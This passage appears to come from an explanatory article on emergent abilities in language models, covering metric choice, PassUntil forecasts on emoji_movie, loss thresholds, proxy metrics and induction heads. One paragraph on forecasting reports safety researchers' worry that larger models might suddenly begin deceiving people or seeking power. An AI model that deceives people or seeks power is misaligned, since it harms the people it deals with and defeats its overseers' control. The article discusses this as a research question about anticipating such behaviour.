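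Barak also describes a case where switching to loss does not remove the jump. He and his coauthors trained networks on parity problems, in which the network has to work out whether certain input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Both error and loss dropped abruptly during training. Only the weights on the relevant bits showed more gradual progress.

### How far the authors' claim goes

In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they wrote only that it was possibly responsible for some of the claimed abilities. In both versions, they wrote that they were not claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

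The published version also allows for other explanations. Some abilities might appear abruptly because the power law has breaks, as Caballero and colleagues propose. Michaud and colleagues suggest that models learn many small, separate skills and can do a task once they have all the skills it requires. Schaeffer and colleagues also say they know of no studies on whether human judgments of quality have thresholds, a question that bears directly on Wei's argument about what users want.

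Later experiments support this more cautious version. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) looked at models trained to add numbers, whose scores fell into two separate groups, high and low. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. Berti and colleagues describe a similar result by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. Models began to learn the biographical facts abruptly, and the change was visible in the loss too. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

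## Can the smooth curve predict the jump? Tests from 2022 to 2026

In 2022, some AI safety researchers thought BIG-bench's smooth log-probability curves might help them anticipate dangerous behavior. They worried that a larger model might start deceiving people or seeking power with no sign of it in smaller models. If the log-probability of correct answers rises before the score does, the log-probability of text showing a dangerous behavior might also rise before any model produces such text. Supporters later narrowed the claim, saying the trend might show whether a behavior would appear, but not when.

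Critics objected that the BIG-bench plot showed log-probability only for seven tasks whose scores jumped. Without the same curves for tasks whose scores stayed flat, nobody could tell whether smooth improvement distinguishes the two groups. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports that Xia and colleagues found smooth improvement in the perplexity of correct options on almost all BIG-bench tasks. This supports the objection, because most of those tasks are not breakthrough tasks.

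Supporters replied that the log-probabilities and the scores came from the same questions, so both probably improve for the same reason. Where the jump occurs should then depend on things a forecaster can find out, such as the definition of success, the length of the answer and how much the probabilities vary between questions. They suggested a blind test in which someone who has seen only the small models' results tries to predict the large models' existing results.

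A larger model may also give a deceptive message a higher log-probability only because it is better at predicting fluent text of any kind. Wei and colleagues had already found a similar effect, in which correct and incorrect options become more probable together. To check for this, developers would have to compare the message's log-probability with that of harmless messages in a similar style.

A smooth curve therefore works as a forecast only if the forecaster chooses the measure before seeing the results, because among dozens of measures a few will match the outcome by chance. The measure also has to predict the score people care about, such as the share of films a model names correctly, not just its own next value.

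### PassUntil and emoji_movie

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to forecast results on emoji_movie itself. They argued that smooth substitutes reveal too little about success on the task, so they kept success as the target but measured it much more finely. Their method, PassUntil, randomly samples a model's answers to the same question until it has succeeded once or twice. One success in 5,000 attempts gives an estimated success rate of 0.0002, whereas an ordinary test with one attempt would almost certainly record a zero.

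The probability of the target string would in principle give the same number without sampling, but a question may have several acceptable answers, and a model can build the same string from different tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, allows at least three ways to write "123".

For the forecast, Hu and colleagues assumed that the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N. This gives

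success rate = exp(−c × N^−α), with α positive

which is Schaeffer and colleagues' formula with the length of the answer absorbed into the constant c. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line, because log(−log(success rate)) equals log c − α × log N. A forecaster can draw the line through the small models and read off the value for a larger one.

The researchers trained two series of seven models, each series ranging from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained one series only on code and the other, which they used for emoji_movie, on a mixture of code and general text. In each series, they used the first six models to predict the performance of the seventh. They drew 50 emoji_movie items at random and removed nine whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model can produce those by accident, leaving 41 items. The prompt included four worked examples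 with reasoning written by GPT-4, and each model had up to 100,000 attempts per question.

They made two forecasts for each task. One fits a single curve to the average success rate. The other fits a curve to each question and averages the results. It uses the loss on the correct answer to fill in questions that the small models almost never got right. The table also includes HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and another BIG-bench task, date understanding. The percentages show how far each forecast was from the observed rate.

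| Task and training text | Observed at 2.4 billion | One curve for the task | One curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 0.05990 | 0.06550 (+9%) | 0.05987 (−0.05%) |
| HumanEval, mixed text | 0.04279 | 0.05191 (+21%) | 0.04402 (+3%) |
| Date understanding, mixed text | 0.00346 | 0.00377 (+9%) | 0.00352 (+2%) |
| emoji_movie, mixed text | 0.002608 | 0.002381 (−9%) | 0.003112 (+19%) |

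The 0.05% error that the paper's abstract highlights is for HumanEval. Fitting each question separately worked better in the first three rows and worse on emoji_movie, and a forecaster could not have known this beforehand.

Both emoji_movie forecasts are fairly close, but neither concerns a jump, because even the largest model succeeded only about once in 380 attempts. On an ordinary test with one attempt at each of the 41 questions, it would have had about a 90% chance of scoring zero. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model, with 2.4 billion parameters, is only 1.6 times the size of the next largest and used about 2.5 times as much training compute.

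Small errors in the slope matter more the further a forecast extrapolates. Suppose someone starts from the observed rate of 0.0026 and forecasts the success rate of a model with 62 billion parameters, the size at which PaLM succeeded. The formula gives 10% with an invented exponent α of 0.3 and 31% with one of 0.5.

The setup also differs from BIG-bench's. Hu and colleagues counted any output that contained the title as correct, which is looser than exact match. They also used prompts with written reasoning, which can change how a task scales, as it did for Kim's plausibility task. Their success rates therefore can't be placed on BIG-bench's curves.

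They also explain that they did not simply use the loss because a loss of 1.0 does not correspond to any fixed accuracy, and questions with similar losses in their data had different success rates. Loss improved the forecasts only after they had measured success directly on many questions and worked out how loss and success rate were related. For the 2022 argument, this means that converting a smooth loss curve into a score first requires some successes to calibrate it.

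### Tasks that improve faster than the formula allows

Hu and colleagues found less predictable behavior on eight small BIG-bench tasks in which the model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight, the success rate rose faster than the straight line, so a line fitted to the smallest models would have underestimated the larger ones. On the other three, at least one of the two smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts per question, which left too little data to fit a line.

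On one of the tasks, larger models tended to do worse. Its example question is "10 − 10 =", with 20 as the answer, so the minus sign apparently means plus. This resembles the problem with modified_arithmetic, where a better grasp of ordinary sums can lower the probability of the correct answer under the hidden rule. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend would have concluded that the ability was disappearing, whether or not a much larger model would have learned the rule.

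The BIG-bench paper had linked breakthroughs to tasks with several steps. Hu and colleagues prove that having several steps cannot account for the acceleration if each step follows the formula. The chance of completing all the steps is the product of the chances for each step, so the terms c × N^−α add up. The sum falls quickly at first because of the steps with larger α, then more slowly as the step with the smallest α comes to make up most of it. For example, suppose one step has c = 4 and α = 0.5 and another has c = 1 and α = 0.1, with N measured in multiples of the smallest model. The combined exponent starts at 0.42 and falls to about 0.26 once the models are 100 times larger. Such a task can still seem to jump on an ordinary axis, but its growth slows relative to the straight line.

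Their explanation is that a model may contain several circuits, groups of components that each solve the task in a different way. If a model's result depends on its best circuit, a slowly improving circuit can determine the results of small models until a faster-improving one overtakes it. The curve they derived from this idea fits the results better, but it has four adjustable numbers instead of two and was fitted to at most seven model sizes. They describe their test of the hypothesis as superficial. If they are right, small models' success rates contain little information about the circuit that determines the results of larger models.

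### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss, the average loss on the text a model learns from, instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models on one collection of English and Chinese text and compared their losses with their scores on 12 tests. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. Using loss removes one source of confusion in the 2022 plots, where larger models had sometimes also been trained on much more text.

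On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. The other four, MMLU, C-Eval and math word problem tests in English and in Chinese, shared the threshold at a loss of about 2.2. The researchers suspect difficulty explains the difference, because RACE, a reading test with much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, was among the eight that improved steadily.

They also found a tipping point on three BIG-bench tasks where Wei and colleagues had reported emergence. But they applied continuous metrics only to MMLU and C-Eval, so their claim that such metrics do not remove the tipping point is untested on the BIG-bench tasks.

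Once the threshold is known, a developer can use scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and the amount of training text, to estimate how large a model must be to reach a loss of 2.2. But the researchers found the threshold by training models past it. They conclude that extrapolating from models with higher losses would not have revealed the ability. Other developers also cannot reuse the number 2.2, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

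Later work also casts doubt on the idea that equal loss means equal ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on Basque text. They trained one version only on Basque and another on a mix with 20% English. The two versions ended with almost identical perplexity on Basque text, but the one trained with English gained eight percentage points on multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, and the other never made that jump. The Basque-only version had lost much of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which did not show up in its perplexity.

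### Ranking training texts with small models

Developers often need to predict something simpler, such as which of two text collections will produce the better model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They then checked how often rankings based on small models put a pair of collections in the same order as the ranking at 1 billion parameters. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right.

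Scoring the small models by the probability they gave to the answers ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, using 0.01% of the target models' compute. The target was still ordinary accuracy, so here a smooth measure did predict the score that matters. The benefit was clearest in programming, where small models solve so few problems that ranking by accuracy was little better than guessing, while ranking by the probability of the correct solution was right for about 80% of pairs.

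On two math benchmarks, the same change made almost no difference. More than 80% of decisions were correct only when Magnusson and colleagues also scored the large models by the probability of the correct answer instead of the number of problems solved.

The best measure also depended on model size. At small sizes, the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the right one. The researchers suggest that this total reflects how much text on the subject a model has seen. Closer to the target size, accuracy and the measures that penalize wrong options tended to do better.

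*DataDecide* shows that likelihoods in small models contain information about large ones. But getting 80% of pairs right is much easier than predicting a score, and locating a jump is harder still. The researchers also tried eight ways of extrapolating across several model sizes, and none beat a simple ranking at one size for the same compute.

### Eighty measures from expert solutions

To find more informative measures, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, recorded how well a model predicts each token of a worked solution by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step when given the earlier ones. They combined ten basic measures, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's top five predictions, with eight ways of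 weighting the tokens to produce 80 proxy metrics.

In one test, they ranked 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. They fitted a combination of the metrics on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every split. The combination's average rank correlation with the true scores was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric, chosen in the same way, and 0.36 for loss on general web text.

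The forecasting test used saved versions of a single model, OLMo-3-7B, from its first 80,000 training steps to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as many steps. The metric for each benchmark was chosen using only the early versions, so the final result did not influence the choice. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

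Results varied widely around the average. The proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a science test, they missed by 6.9 points, while the compute-based forecast was almost exactly right. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that no single metric works best everywhere and that they have not tested how sensitive the results are to the selection procedure. They also have not forecast accuracy on hard reasoning benchmarks, where early scores are closest to zero and a jump would matter most. All the forecasts follow one model through training, so they don't show that the method can predict large models' results from small ones.

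### Forecasting the jump itself

Snell and colleagues made a more direct attempt, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They fine-tuned small models (trained them further) on examples of the target task, which makes an ability appear at a lower level of general capability. They measured how this shift depends on the number of examples and used the result to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. The method worked for models with up to four times as much training compute. LaMDA's jump on modified_arithmetic lies between two models that differ about fivefold in compute, so a fourfold forecast would not quite reach from one model to the next in the 2022 plots.

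Scoring parts of a test separately can also help predict a jump. Wu and Lo, whose work Berti and colleagues summarize, divided questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose, while on easy questions it rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends canceled out, so the overall score looked flat before it climbed. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, which predicted the climb better than a single S-shaped curve did. But they sorted the questions by difficulty using existing results, which a forecaster facing a new task would not have.

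In a broader test, Ye, Fu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict missing results in BIG-bench's records from the others. Berti and colleagues report that it explained over 95% of the variation when the missing results were a random sample. It did worse on combinations of task and model family it had not seen. It also did worse on emergent abilities than on others, although emergent abilities were not completely unpredictable. The high figure mostly shows that neighboring models and similar tasks have similar results.

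Chance differences between training runs also limit prediction. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes two groups of runs, one scoring higher than the other. Berti and colleagues explain that the probability of a run landing in the high-scoring group increases smoothly with model size. A forecaster might therefore be able to estimate the chance of a jump, but not whether the next run will have one. Most large models are trained only once, so whether a published curve shows a sharp jump or a gentle slope can depend on luck.

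### Sharp changes within one training run

Some continuous measures change sharply as a single model trains. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives an example from Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss at the 50th token from its loss at the 500th. This difference changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. In the same period, the model formed induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.

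Both the overall loss and the difference are continuous measures. The overall loss looks smooth because it averages over many things a model learns at once, so one ability can appear quickly without moving the average much. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports something similar in a 3.6-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare. Measures of the model's vocabulary shifted together as its output changed from fragments to coherent words, although the loss curves showed no clear break.

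A measure can also change sharply without any one component changing sharply. The review cites controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads gradually took on the copying behavior, and their combined effect produced an abrupt improvement.

Researchers have also looked inside models for earlier signs of a jump. In small networks that learn modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock), accuracy on new questions stays low for a long time and then rises suddenly. Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network, worked out how it solved the problems, and built a measure of that mechanism. Across earlier versions of the network, this measure rose gradually while accuracy was flat.

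This is strong evidence of gradual progress before a jump, but the researchers needed the finished network to know what to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is retrospective in this way. In one of the few studies that tried to forecast an outcome, Biderman and colleagues used smaller models and partly trained ones to predict which passages a full-size model would memorize.
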